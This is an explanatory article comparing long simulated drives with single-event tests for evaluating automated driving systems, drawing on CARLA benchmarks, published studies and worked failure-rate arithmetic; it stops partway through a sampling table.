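# Long simulated drives for testing automated driving systems

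## What a long simulated drive is

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a human driver. Developers test these systems on real roads and in simulation, where the software drives a simulated car through a computer model of streets, traffic and weather. A long simulated drive, also called trip-level simulation, is one continuous trip through that model from a start to a destination, with many situations on the way. The usual alternative is the single-event test, which lasts a few seconds or a few hundred metres and is designed to produce one chosen event, such as another car cutting in.

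The reasons for simulating are mostly practical. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the open-source simulator that most examples in this section come from. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues pointed out that running even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and that one car cannot gather enough rare cases. Some of these, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

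### The simulation loop

The ego vehicle is the simulated vehicle that the driving system under test controls. The simulator controls all other road users, which make up the background traffic.

A drive advances in short time steps. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, trained one of their systems at ten steps per simulated second. At each step, the simulator computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register from its current position and sends those readings to the driving system, which returns a command for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then applies the command to its physical model of the ego vehicle, moves the background traffic and advances the clock. It computes the next readings from this new state, and the cycle repeats until the trip ends.

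*Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, the manual for the CARLA simulator's main public benchmark, tells developers to write one function. The benchmark software calls this function once per time step with the sensor data and a timestamp, and the function must return a vehicle command. For systems built on ROS, a widely used robotics framework, the benchmark by default waits for a command that matches the current frame. No simulated time therefore passes while a driving system spends half a second computing a command, although a car on a road would travel several metres in that time.

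CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* describes the route given to the driving system as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a coarse instruction such as "turn left at the intersection". The system decides how to drive between the points and may use up to eight cameras, two lidars (laser scanners) and four radars. The trip ends early if the ego vehicle strays more than 30 metres from its route or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.

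The simulated traffic around the tested car can be quite simple. In the 2017 version of CARLA, cars kept to their lanes, obeyed lights and speed limits, and followed basic rules at intersections. Pedestrians tended to use pavements and crossings but could cross anywhere. When a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and soon added another elsewhere, so the trip continued without the aftermath of a real collision.

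Engineers call this closed-loop simulation because the driving system's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded human drive and measure how far the system's planned path is from the human's, but the plan never moves the car. The two methods can rank systems differently. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several driving systems both ways. UniAD-Base had a lower average open-loop error than TCP-traj (0.73 metres against 1.70), but in closed-loop simulation it completed under 10% of the test routes without an infraction (a recorded failure, such as a collision or running a red light), while TCP-traj completed 27%. A long drive has to be closed-loop because small differences in speed or lane choice soon put the ego vehicle somewhere the recorded car never was.

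### Situations, exposure and the operational design domain

A situation is one particular encounter that the ego vehicle must handle, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic in rain. No two are identical, so anyone counting them has to group them into situation classes, and how finely to divide them is a choice. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists 21 numbered kinds of event, a few with variants. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) counts 38 types in the benchmark built on that list, and Jia and colleagues count 39.

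Exposure is how often a kind of situation occurs per kilometre or hour of driving. It varies widely with place and time. A car on village roads may go weeks without a motorway merge, while a taxi near an airport makes dozens a day.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the makers of a driving system intend it to work. One company might restrict its cars to city streets below 60 km/h, inside a mapped area, with no snow. The domain determines which situation classes belong in the test. It also determines which exposure figures to use, because a national average over all roads does not describe the traffic of any particular service.

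### One commute, two kinds of test

On a commute of about 12 kilometres, a car might pull out of a parking bay on a residential street, turn left across traffic onto a main road, join and leave a motorway, and finish among traffic lights, cyclists and delivery vans in a city centre.

An engineer can test how an automated car responds to sudden braking on the motorway without simulating the rest of the drive. CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios* includes a test in which the ego vehicle follows another car that slows and stops. The test ends when the ego vehicle has stopped close behind the other car or time runs out. The engineer can set the opening speed and gap and repeat the test hundreds of times with small changes. If the ego vehicle hits the car in front, there is little doubt about which event caused the collision.

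On the full commute, the ego vehicle may meet the same braking car, but its own earlier driving determines its speed, its lane and the gap between them. Its mistakes also carry forward. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a system that met roadworks in its lane, waited correctly for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pulled out around them. Once the traffic cones left the camera image, it stayed in the wrong lane, where it often hit an oncoming vehicle. Their routes were short but happened to run far enough past the cones to show this, whereas the system would have passed a test that ended at the last cone.

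Other failures depend more on time than on distance. A known weakness of systems that learn by imitating recorded driving is that they may stop and never set off again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by making the car creep forward at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds whenever it has stood still for 55 seconds. Few single-event tests last long enough to reveal this problem.

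### Free-running and seeded drives

Long drives come in two forms, and people who report results do not always say which one they used. In a free-running drive, situations arise only from the road and the background traffic. In a seeded drive, the test designer also places scripted events along the route.

The hardest task in the original CARLA paper was a free-running drive with no scripted events, though it was short by later standards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues placed the ego vehicle in one of two towns with moving cars and pedestrians and gave it a destination, on average 770 metres away in one town and 360 metres away in the other. They let the driving systems ignore speed limits and traffic lights, so the task left out a good part of ordinary driving.

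In the later CARLA benchmarks, each route has its own set of events at fixed positions, such as a parked car opening a door into the lane or an emergency vehicle coming up from behind. Zimmerlin and colleagues count around 100 events per route on the official validation routes, which average 12.39 kilometres. That is about one event every 124 metres, or every nine seconds at 50 km/h, which is far more frequent than on a real commute.

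A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that situation class *k* has an exposure of *e*ₖ encounters per kilometre, and that the driving system fails in a fraction *p*ₖ of them. The expected number of failures per kilometre is then

*F* = *e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + *e*₃*p*₃ + …

with one term for every class in the operational design domain. A free-running drive estimates *F* directly, and the estimate is only as good as the match between simulated and real exposure. A seeded drive estimates the *p*ₖ values of the events that the designer chose, and somebody has to supply the exposures from real traffic data before those values yield a rate.

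As an invented example, suppose a parked car opens its door into the ego vehicle's path once every 2,000 kilometres, and the system fails one time in 50. Door openings then cause one failure per 100,000 kilometres. A free-running drive would have to cover several hundred thousand kilometres to show the problem reliably, whereas a seeded drive could stage 500 door openings and record about ten failures. But dividing those ten failures by the distance driven would give a failure rate that applies only to the test. The formula also treats *p*ₖ as a fixed property of the system. When events follow each other every few seconds, the ego vehicle may still be recovering from the last one, and may fail more often than it would on a quieter road.

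Collision rates from simulated drives are useful for comparing systems on the same routes, but they can be far too high to treat as crash rates for real streets. Chitta and colleagues tested their system on seeded routes with a car at every starting position the simulator allowed, and recorded 2.45 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre. Even their rule-based expert, which read the exact positions of all road users from the simulator, had 0.28 per kilometre, or about one every three and a half kilometres.

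Seeded drives normally include background traffic, so unscripted situations arise between the scripted events. Logging whether each infraction happened during a scripted event is useful because only those outside the events provide evidence about ordinary driving, and only if the traffic density is realistic.

### CARLA and its benchmarks

CARLA is a free simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. Its first version had two towns with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, so a 12-kilometre trip would have meant repeating the same few streets. Long routes became practical as the maps grew, and the current official routes run through much larger towns. The simulator is still being developed. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced left-hand traffic and a tool that re-renders the simulator's output in other weather and lighting. The benchmarks adopt new versions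 more slowly, and Leaderboard 2.1 still uses version 0.9.14.

The table gives the layout of the benchmarks that come up most often. The distances in the last column are sums over all routes.

| Benchmark | Routes | Route length | Scripted events per route | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 10 | about 0.5–2.1 km | several | 12.3 km |
| Longest6 | 36 | average 1.5–2 km (sources differ) | several, of seven types | 54–72 km |
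| Leaderboard 2.0, training routes | 90 | average 8.67 km | about 100 | 780.6 km |
| Leaderboard 2.0, validation routes | 20 | average 12.39 km | about 100 | 247.6 km |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | about 150 m | 1 | 33 km |

The meaning of "long" has changed. *M2DA* (2024) lists the lengths of the ten Town05 Long routes, which add up to about the length of one average Leaderboard 2.0 validation route. *DiffE2E* (2025) describes the companion set, Town05 Short, as ten routes of 100 to 500 metres with three intersections each, compared with ten on each long route.

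Chitta and colleagues built Longest6 from 76 public CARLA routes by keeping the six longest in each of six towns. They put the average length at 1.5 kilometres, as do Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) in *PlanT 2.0*. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, give about 2 kilometres for the version converted to the current software. Some of the uncertainty comes from variation between towns, for which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports averages from 899 metres in Town 1 to 2,117 metres in Town 6. Differences in measurement probably contribute too. The totals in CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 1.0* work out at about 2.26 kilometres for each of the 76 parent routes, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.5 for a selection of the longest. Failures per kilometre on Longest6 are therefore more reliable when calculated from the measured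 distance driven than from the nominal length. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that the converted version also keeps the older, easier events, so it tests simpler driving than Leaderboard 2.0 does.

Bench2Drive is a set of single-event tests, although it runs in the same simulator as the long drives and uses many of the same events. Jia and colleagues built five short routes for each of 44 types of event, varying the place and weather, so that they could score individual skills separately. Long routes can also easily be turned into single-event tests. Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the long official routes into pieces with one event each, then sampled 400 of the validation pieces to make their own short benchmark.

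### How long routes became a test

Driving systems were judged by whole trips before these simulators existed. In early 2009 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers of its new self-driving car project to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. *In the driver's seat* (2020), published by Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, reports that the first route was completed by December 2009 and the last by mid-2010. The drives took place on public roads and, according to Waymo, used Toyota Prius cars. Page chose interesting stretches of road, which according to VentureBeat's *Google's self-driving cars have driven over 1 million miles* included the Golden Gate Bridge, the bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco and El Camino Real, with its more than 200 traffic lights. In this report's terms, these were free-running drives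 on hand-picked routes, and a single intervention, even at mile 99, failed the whole attempt.

Shared long-route tests in simulation developed around the CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge, a competition held every year from 2019 to 2024. The 76 routes that Longest6 draws on came out with the first edition. In September 2020, CARLA's developers opened a permanent public leaderboard, announced in *release 0.9.10* (2020). It ranked entries by their driving score on routes that entrants could not see beforehand. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

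Chitta and colleagues reported that one evaluation on the official server took over 100 hours and that each team had 200 hours a month, enough for only one full run. They designed Longest6 so that researchers could run a similar test on their own machines as often as they liked. Leaderboard 2.0 then introduced far longer routes and added events that CARLA's built-in drivers could not handle. Version 2.1, which the CARLA team introduced in March 2025, changed the penalty formula but not the routes or events. The organisers did not hold the challenge in 2025.

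At the end of that year, Nguyen and colleagues still described CARLA as the only widely used simulator that supports evaluation over long routes. Most newer simulators replay or reconstruct recorded drives, and the recording runs out after a short distance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that simulators that generate new surroundings as the car drives may avoid this limit.

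## When to use long drives and when to use single-event tests

*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, built by researchers at Waymo, of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues suggest. It is a world model, a learned model that generates how the surroundings of the ego vehicle evolve, and it keeps adding and removing traffic as the vehicle crosses a city. Most simulators based on recordings cover events of under ten seconds. The case for long drives can start with Tan and colleagues' list of things that nobody can learn about a car from such a short clip.

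### What a whole trip can reveal

Some measures apply only to whole trips. Tan and colleagues mention travel time compared with that of average human drivers, and the quality of pick-ups and drop-offs. A cautious system that waits five seconds longer than necessary at each of 60 junctions could pass a separate test at every one, but its passengers would arrive five minutes late. The quality of a drop-off depends on the approach, since a car that reaches the destination in the wrong lane may have to go round the block.

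Other events take a long time, such as encounters with emergency vehicles, the example Tan and colleagues give. The Waymo recordings they used last 9.1 seconds each. An ambulance that starts 300 metres behind the ego vehicle and gains on it at 30 km/h needs 36 seconds to catch up. The ego vehicle also has to find somewhere to pull over, let the ambulance pass and rejoin the traffic. A designer could script all this as one event, but the test would have to run for a minute or more in believable traffic, which would make it much like a piece of a long drive.

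Long drives also produce combinations of events that nobody thought to script. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving systems by letting them practise among copies of themselves, then ran them on CARLA routes. The systems strayed from the assigned route in 45% of cases, often, it seemed, because a group of stopped vehicles was in the way. One car began a right turn towards its next route point, met the stopped vehicles and swung back onto the main road. A designer might write separate tests for right turns and stationary traffic but never combine them.

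Long drives can also show the after-effects of earlier decisions, as with the car that passed the roadworks correctly but stayed in the wrong lane. Systems that learn by imitating human drivers are especially prone to these after-effects. Their training data consists mostly of cars in sensible positions at sensible speeds, so a small error can put the ego vehicle in a situation the data seldom covers, where its next decision is likely to be worse. *LaWanle* (2026) describes errors compounding in this way once a system leaves the states that the human driver visited. *BLUE* (2026) treats Longest6 as a test of this problem because early errors can affect the rest of the drive.

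Long drives are also the direct way to estimate failures per kilometre, which Tan and colleagues would like to do before each software release. These rates depend heavily on the other drivers. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow, an earlier system that also learned among copies of itself. When it also drove the other cars in an evaluation, it covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). On CARLA's Longest6 routes, where the simulator controlled the other cars, it had 0.08 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, or about one every 12.5 kilometres. Some of the difference must come from the change of simulator, and the other cars may have caused some of the collisions. Even so, a failure rate is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic.

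### What short tests do better

An engineer who controls the whole test can change one thing and keep the rest the same. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies this principle in a set of 200 CARLA routes. Each route with an unfamiliar element, such as a new layout or odd behaviour by another road user, is paired with a familiar version of the same situation. The average success rate fell by 22.8% on the unfamiliar versions, and the pairing makes it reasonable to attribute the fall to the unfamiliar element. This comparison would be much harder on a long drive, where earlier driving affects the car's state when it reaches the event.

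Short tests also make it easier to identify what went wrong. Jia and colleagues objected that scores from long routes are noisy and, according to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), that long routes entangle failure modes. For example, if a car clips a parked van, stops across a junction and runs out of time, the log shows a collision, a blockage and an unfinished route, even though one mistake caused all three.

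Short tests are quick to repeat, which matters because CARLA runs are not exactly reproducible. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, found that its camera images vary slightly between runs even when the simulated world is identical, so they ran each of their short tests five times. In one test, TransFuser started from rest at a yield sign while another car was already at the junction. TransFuser hit the other car in four runs and got stuck in that car's path in the fifth. Five runs of a 30-second test take two and a half minutes of simulated time, whereas a single run of a 12-kilometre route takes about a quarter of an hour at 50 km/h. Two runs of the long route that differ slightly near the start may also have quite different traffic around the ego vehicle by the end.

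Much of that quarter of an hour tests very little. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that a car can follow another down a motorway for a long way using one simple rule for keeping its distance, while every kilometre counts as a success. It can even get through real conflicts by luck. Suppose that the ego vehicle is *x*ₑ metres from a merge and travelling at speed *v*ₑ, and that a car on the main road is *x*ₐ metres away and travelling at *v*ₐ. If neither changes speed, they can collide only if both are within *d* metres of the merge at the same time, which requires

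|*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ − *x*ₐ/*v*ₐ| ≤ *d*/*v*ₑ + *d*/*v*ₐ

At equal speeds this becomes |*x*ₑ − *x*ₐ| ≤ 2*d*. With *d* at 5 metres, a car that ignores the main road will still merge without a collision whenever the two distances differ by more than 10 metres. Li and colleagues want each test to put the ego vehicle in a situation where it will fail unless it changes its speed. Few moments on a free-running drive do this. Randomly chosen routes can also miss whole types of road. For example, CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts.

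Designers can easily make a single-event test too hard, though, and the test is only fair if a competent driver could pass it. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of accidents from AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches automatically for dangerous situations. The other simulated cars were at fault in 151 of its 192 accidents. They were also at fault in all 1,109 accidents from another method, which started them at random positions and kept them at constant speeds.

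Pass rates on difficult events do not describe ordinary driving either. *LaWanle* cites a benchmark of 28 kinds of event in which the best of 20 learned systems succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 81% for a planner that follows hand-written rules. Single-event tests also cover only the events that somebody has thought of.

### Does safe driving break down into local conflicts?

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and his co-authors respond to the worry about unforeseen situations by arguing that safe driving can be reduced to handling a limited number of local conflicts. Dangerous conflicts arise in a few kinds of situation, such as merges, crossings and lane changes. In each, the ego vehicle has to deal mainly with the vehicle in front and the first vehicle arriving on a path that meets its own. If a system handles each kind of conflict safely,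 it should handle any sequence of them, however long the route. Testers could then establish safety with a modest number of short tests.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, prove a version of this claim. They sort everything a vehicle meets into three types of configuration: open road, merging and crossing. In each, the vehicle has a free space, which is the stretch of its route that it may use given the traffic rules and the obstacles ahead. If *B*(*v*) is the distance that the vehicle needs to stop from speed *v*, the basic condition is

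*B*(*v*) ≤ length of the free space ahead

When the vehicle approaches a merge or crossing, its free space at first ends at the sign or traffic light, so it must be able to stop there. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop under steady braking at 3.4 metres per second squared. The vehicle continues only if the junction's rules allow it and it has room to stop behind the vehicle in front. At a yield sign, for example, it must be able to clear the conflict zone before an arriving car could get there at the speed limit.

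The proof goes one time step at a time. If all vehicles are in safe configurations at one moment, their free spaces do not overlap. Each vehicle stays inside its own free space during the next step, so none of them collide. Bozga and Sifakis then show that every configuration is still safe at the end of the step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, however long the drive.

But the proof rests on strong assumptions. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate perception system has already produced a correct picture of the surroundings and that every vehicle obeys the rules. They also assume that junctions are far enough apart that a vehicle never has two in view at once, which rules out many city streets. The view ahead must never shrink, whereas on a real road a van can pull out and hide the junction. They also exclude the case in which two cars stop at an all-way stop at exactly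 the same time, because each would wait for the other. Those cars would be safe but would never move, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trip finishes.

The theorem is also hard to use as a replacement for long drives because it applies to vehicles that follow the prescribed policies, and a tester usually has a finished system that may not. A few short tests can stand in for a whole route only if the system responds consistently whenever it meets the same local conflict. Sifakis and his co-authors checked this themselves on eight openly available systems in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, and the results count against replacing long drives with short tests.

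Five of the eight systems failed easier versions of a conflict after passing harder ones, and seven were inconsistent even in braking. For example, when Li and colleagues started Apollo, an open-source driving system, at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed from 30.

All eight driving systems accelerated inconsistently. In one test, CARLA's built-in driver started at 5 metres per second, sped up and crossed a junction safely ahead of another car. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second. When the researchers started a new test from that position and speed, with the other car where it had been at that moment, the built-in driver accelerated less and crashed. In another test, LMDrive, a system that uses a large language model, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added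 a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

The local-conflict argument is therefore more useful for designing driving systems than for testing existing ones, though it is still a sensible guide to which short tests to write. A short test that starts the ego vehicle in the middle of a manoeuvre may produce a crash that would not have happened on a continuous drive, or miss one that would. Long drives do not solve the problem of inconsistency either, because a good merge at kilometre three is weak evidence about the merge at kilometre nine. Li and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should build systems to behave consistently, but testers have to work with the system as it is.

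### Four systems tested both ways

In their January 2025 comparison of the two approaches, Li and colleagues tested four research systems: InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive. These systems rely largely on neural networks to turn sensor readings into driving commands or a planned path.

The short tests covered merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. Li and colleagues first measured how each system braked and accelerated, then calculated the smallest gap it could get through safely. For example, if the ego vehicle needs *T* seconds to clear a crossing and the speed limit on the other road is *V*, the arriving car must start at least *V* × *T* away. They then tested gaps above and below this limit. The ego vehicle always had a safe option, even if that was to wait, and the system under test also drove the arriving car. A collision therefore pointed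 to a fault in that system.

The long drives used four sets of seeded routes: Town05 Long, Longest6, and two sets of shorter routes called NEAT and LangAuto. The 120 routes total about 120 kilometres. The simulator added 100 to 200 background vehicles, depending on the map.

| System | Top speed | Stop-sign violations per km, Town05 Long | Timeouts on 120 routes | Merging accidents on the routes | Lane changes in the short tests |
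|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 18 km/h | 0 | 31 | 0 | 119 accidents in 730 tests |
| MILE | 23.4 km/h | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | None completed |
| TransFuser | 14.4 km/h | 1.54 | 3 | 0 | None completed |
| LMDrive | 23.4 km/h | 0 | 7 | 0 | None completed |

The routes exposed failures in routine driving. TransFuser ran about three stop signs every two kilometres on Town05 Long. The short tests did not include stop signs, because Li and colleagues considered stopping at one too simple to count as a critical situation. At red lights, InterFuser usually stopped in the middle of the road, well short of the junction, and often waited through several light cycles before crossing it. This caused most of its 31 timeouts. A test that checked only for collisions and red-light violations would have missed the problem, because each stop was safe enough on its own.

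The short tests were much better at finding accidents in tight gaps. All four systems had merging accidents in the short tests, but InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had none on the routes. At junctions where the ego vehicle had to give way, InterFuser and LMDrive had accidents in the short tests but none on the routes. Li and colleagues do not report how many merges the routes contained, so the three systems may have avoided merging accidents there only because few merges were difficult. For comparison, they counted only six events across all the routes in which the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, and three that called for a lane change around a slow vehicle.

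Some of the short-test results were misleading too. InterFuser and MILE did relatively well at traffic lights because they drove on regardless of the colour. On Town05 Long, MILE ran 1.71 red lights per kilometre, and most violations by the four systems happened when the light had been red for a while. TransFuser completed no lane changes in the short tests, but it started those tests only 1.9 metres behind a stationary car. It did change lanes on the long routes, though it had several accidents doing so.

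Long drives and single-event tests both revealed LMDrive's most obvious fault, which was ignoring its assigned route. It ended 61 of the 120 routes this way, and in the single-event tests it often turned right when it should have gone straight.

Some seeded events were more useful than others. One kind, in which the ego vehicle meets three patches of damaged road, occurred 404 times in the four sets, or about 27% of all the events that Li and colleagues counted. It never caused an accident, possibly because top speeds were low and it is hard to lose control at 20 km/h. These 404 events therefore raised the total but did not help distinguish good systems from bad ones.

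Accidents in ordinary traffic also had to be sorted by fault. Background vehicles were at fault in 25 of the 104 accidents, but the benchmark penalises the ego vehicle in the same way for all of them. TransFuser had the second-highest average score on all four sets and caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

All four are older research systems, and Li and colleagues warn that low top speeds can hide design flaws. The routes averaged 0.6 to 1.6 kilometres, at most about a tenth as long as current official CARLA routes, so the study provides little evidence about drives of ten kilometres or more. Li and colleagues also designed the short tests and had an interest in their doing well. Even so, they conclude that the two methods complement each other, and the results support this.

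### Faults that need long running

The best-documented fault of this kind is the deadlock, in which a car stops and never sets off again. Sisask and colleagues report that their systems became blocked in 17% of cases on CARLA routes. In one typical case, the ego vehicle pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked in time but then stayed facing each other, because neither the system under test nor the simulator's driver acted to resolve the deadlock. A test that ended once the risk of collision had passed would have recorded a success. In other cases, the ego vehicle stopped halfway round a tight turn although it had room to finish.

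Detecting a blockage takes time rather than distance, so a single-event test can catch a deadlock if it keeps running for a few minutes after the cars stop. Blockages also occurred in the short tests by Li and colleagues. At yield signs, for example, LMDrive and the arriving car sometimes both entered the junction and got stuck. On the long routes, most blockages followed a collision, and some began when background vehicles got stuck among themselves, so anyone reading the log should check what happened before the car stopped.

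Faults that depend on accumulated distance are harder to find in the literature. An obvious candidate is localisation drift, in which small errors in a car's estimate of its own position build up over time. Clear examples from simulated drives seem rare, and some experiments could not produce any. Sisask and colleagues, for instance, supplied detailed map geometry and the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. Software that gradually slows down is another candidate, but a simulator that pauses its clock while the system computes would hide the delay. Anyone using long drives to look for such faults should first check that the simulation allows them to occur.

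### Matching the test to the purpose

Most projects need both types of test. A long drive can show that something is wrong, and a set of short tests can then show when it happens and whether a repair works. Running short tests first is also useful, because a system that fails basic merging tests is hardly worth running for hundreds of kilometres.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
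| Compare two software versions on one manoeuvre | Single-event test, repeated several times | Use identical starting conditions |
| Find the smallest gap a system can handle | Single-event tests with varying gaps | Make sure a safe response exists |
| Find the cause of a failure seen on a long drive | Single-event test rebuilt from the log | Include the seconds before the event, as the system may act differently without them |
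| Check routine behaviour, such as stopping at signs | Long drive, or simple single-event tests | Count how often the behaviour was required |
| Find unforeseen combinations | Free-running drive | Expect long stretches in which little happens |
| Test known rare events in the course of a trip | Seeded drive, which makes them more frequent | Do not read the result as a real-world failure rate |
| Find after-effects of a manoeuvre | Long drive, or a single-event test that continues well past the event | Record the original mistake as well as the later failure |
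| Find deadlocks | Either type, with a time limit of several minutes | Separate them from blockages after collisions |
| Measure travel time and drop-off quality | Free-running drive from start to destination | Use realistic traffic and traffic-light timings |
| Estimate failures per kilometre | Free-running drives, or single-event failure rates combined with real exposure figures | Record who was at fault and describe the traffic |

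## Choosing routes, lengths and conditions

The route, length, weather and lighting of a long drive determine much of the mix of situations the ego vehicle will face, before the simulator adds any other road users. If no route includes a roundabout, the drives cannot test how the vehicle handles one, however realistic the traffic is.

### From a design domain to a list of drives

The first step is to write down the operational design domain. According to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), Waymo's domain at the time covered places, road types, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic laws. Published specifications for such descriptions now include ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, both cited in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024).

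A domain only sets limits. It may permit driving in rain, for example, but the planner also needs to know how often it rains and how many trips people make when it does. According to the 2019 survey, Uber had people drive an area manually before testing there. Its staff then tagged the camera and lidar recordings with details such as road curvature and traffic controls, and used them to build simulation tests.

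The domain also limits which human drivers make a fair comparison. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, the data scientist Feng Guo points out that companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. Crash figures from those places are weak evidence of how the same cars would perform on the roads ordinary drivers use.

The next step is to turn the map into a graph, with junctions as points and road segments as the lines between them. Each segment is stored with its length, speed limit and number of lanes. A route is a path through the graph. *Route coverage testing for autonomous vehicles via map modeling* (2021) uses a Petri net, a related kind of diagram in which roads are places, junctions are the transitions between them, and traffic signs are labels.

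The planner then sorts the junctions into classes. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses four features: how many roads meet, at what angles, whether the junction has traffic lights, stop signs or neither, and whether it has pedestrian crossings. A planner interested in motorways would need other features, such as the length of slip roads.

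Picking a start and a destination at random and letting a route planner join them is easy, but it treats a cul-de-sac and an airport as equally likely destinations. It can also miss uncommon road layouts. If 1% of possible routes include a roundabout, the chance that none of *n* random routes includes one is 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 routes and 5% for 300.

The final step is to choose the weather, time of day and traffic density. Drawing them separately produces unrealistic combinations, such as rush-hour traffic at three in the morning. It is better to draw the date and hour first, then a traffic density recorded at that hour on that kind of road, then weather from local records for that time of year. The date and hour also determine the sun's position. Conditions should change during a long drive. For example, a one-hour trip that starts in London at half past three on a December afternoon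 should end in near-darkness.

Li and colleagues warn that increasing traffic density does not necessarily lead to more violations, because vehicles in dense traffic move slowly.

### Covering the route types on a map

A city map contains far more routes than anyone can simulate, and many are nearly the same. *Route Coverage Testing for Autonomous Vehicles via Map Modeling* therefore measures how many *types* of route the tests have covered:

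route coverage = route types driven ÷ route types on the map

A route type combines features of the junction with features of the driving on either side of it. *Topology coverage*, a web page about the method, gives the driving features as the numbers of lane changes before and after the junction. The method treats all routes of one type as equivalent and tests one example. The researchers used it on a map of part of San Francisco and found six kinds of fault in Apollo, an open-source driving system.

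Tang and colleagues extended the idea by building new maps with one junction of each kind. Their San Francisco map had 91 junctions, 88 with traffic lights and three with stop signs. They classified junctions by the number of roads (three or four), the type of control, and whether there were crossings. This gave eight combinations, so each new map needed only eight junctions. A program chose the angles between the roads at random from the range found on the San Francisco map.

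They then ran Apollo on the original map and on three generated ones, and counted how many lines of its planning code ran on each. The count was 8,275 on the original map and 8,232, 8,205 and 8,238 on the generated ones, so by this measure 83 of the 91 junctions added almost nothing.

Counting the lines of code that run is a narrow measure. The lights in these tests were always green, so Apollo never used its routine for turning right on red, and the position and traffic data came from dummy messages. Some of the extra lines that ran on the original map handled mistakes in the map file, such as missing identifiers for crossings. The generated maps had no such mistakes, but a car in a real city may well encounter some. Counting lines is also of little use for a driving system that is mainly a neural network, because much the same code runs whatever the camera input.

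When Tang and colleagues added junctions with no signs or lights, taken from another map, the number of combinations rose to 12, but the code coverage hardly changed. Apollo was treating these junctions as ordinary stretches of road. This suggests that the method can also guide further testing by showing where the system makes no distinction between two very different classes.

### Four ways to sample

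Including every junction type once changes how common each type is. On the San Francisco map, 3% of junctions had stop signs, compared with half in the generated map that Tang and colleagues describe in detail. This matters more if the test is meant to estimate a real-world failure rate than if it is meant to produce a list of faults.

Sampling trips in proportion to real driving is the most direct way to estimate a failure rate. The planner draws trips from records of where and when people travel, so a route with twice the traffic is twice as likely to appear. The share of situations the system fails in simulation then estimates the share it would fail on the road, as long as the simulated traffic is also realistic. As with random routes, uncommon classes of situation hardly appear, so the planner learns little about each of them.

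Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the domain into classes and guaranteeing each a number of tests. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes a simple version with 216 classes. A program generates a random map and checks which class it belongs to. If that class is still empty, the simulator runs the map. Otherwise, the program discards the map and generates another. If all 216 classes were equally likely, filling every one would take about 1,290 maps on average, of which the simulator would run only 216. Filling them would take more maps if some classes were much rarer than others, but generating a map usually takes much less computing than simulating a drive on it.

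A planner can estimate an overall failure rate from a stratified sample by multiplying each class's failure rate by a weight for how common the class is and adding the results, as with seeded drives. The weight here is the class's share of real situations.

Suppose a tester drives through 400 traffic-light junctions and 400 stop-sign junctions, and counts four failures at the lights and 40 at the stop signs. The raw failure rate is 44 in 800, or 5.5%. Weighted by the San Francisco proportions, it is (88/91 × 1%) + (3/91 × 10%), or about 1.3%. This weighting assumes equal traffic at every junction. If the stop signs are on quiet streets, they make up less than 3/91 of real encounters, and the true rate is lower still.

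Combinatorial designs cover combinations of conditions. With four conditions at three levels each there are 81 possible drives, but nine are enough for every *pair* of levels to occur together:

| Drive | Weather | Light | Traffic | Main road type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Light | Residential |
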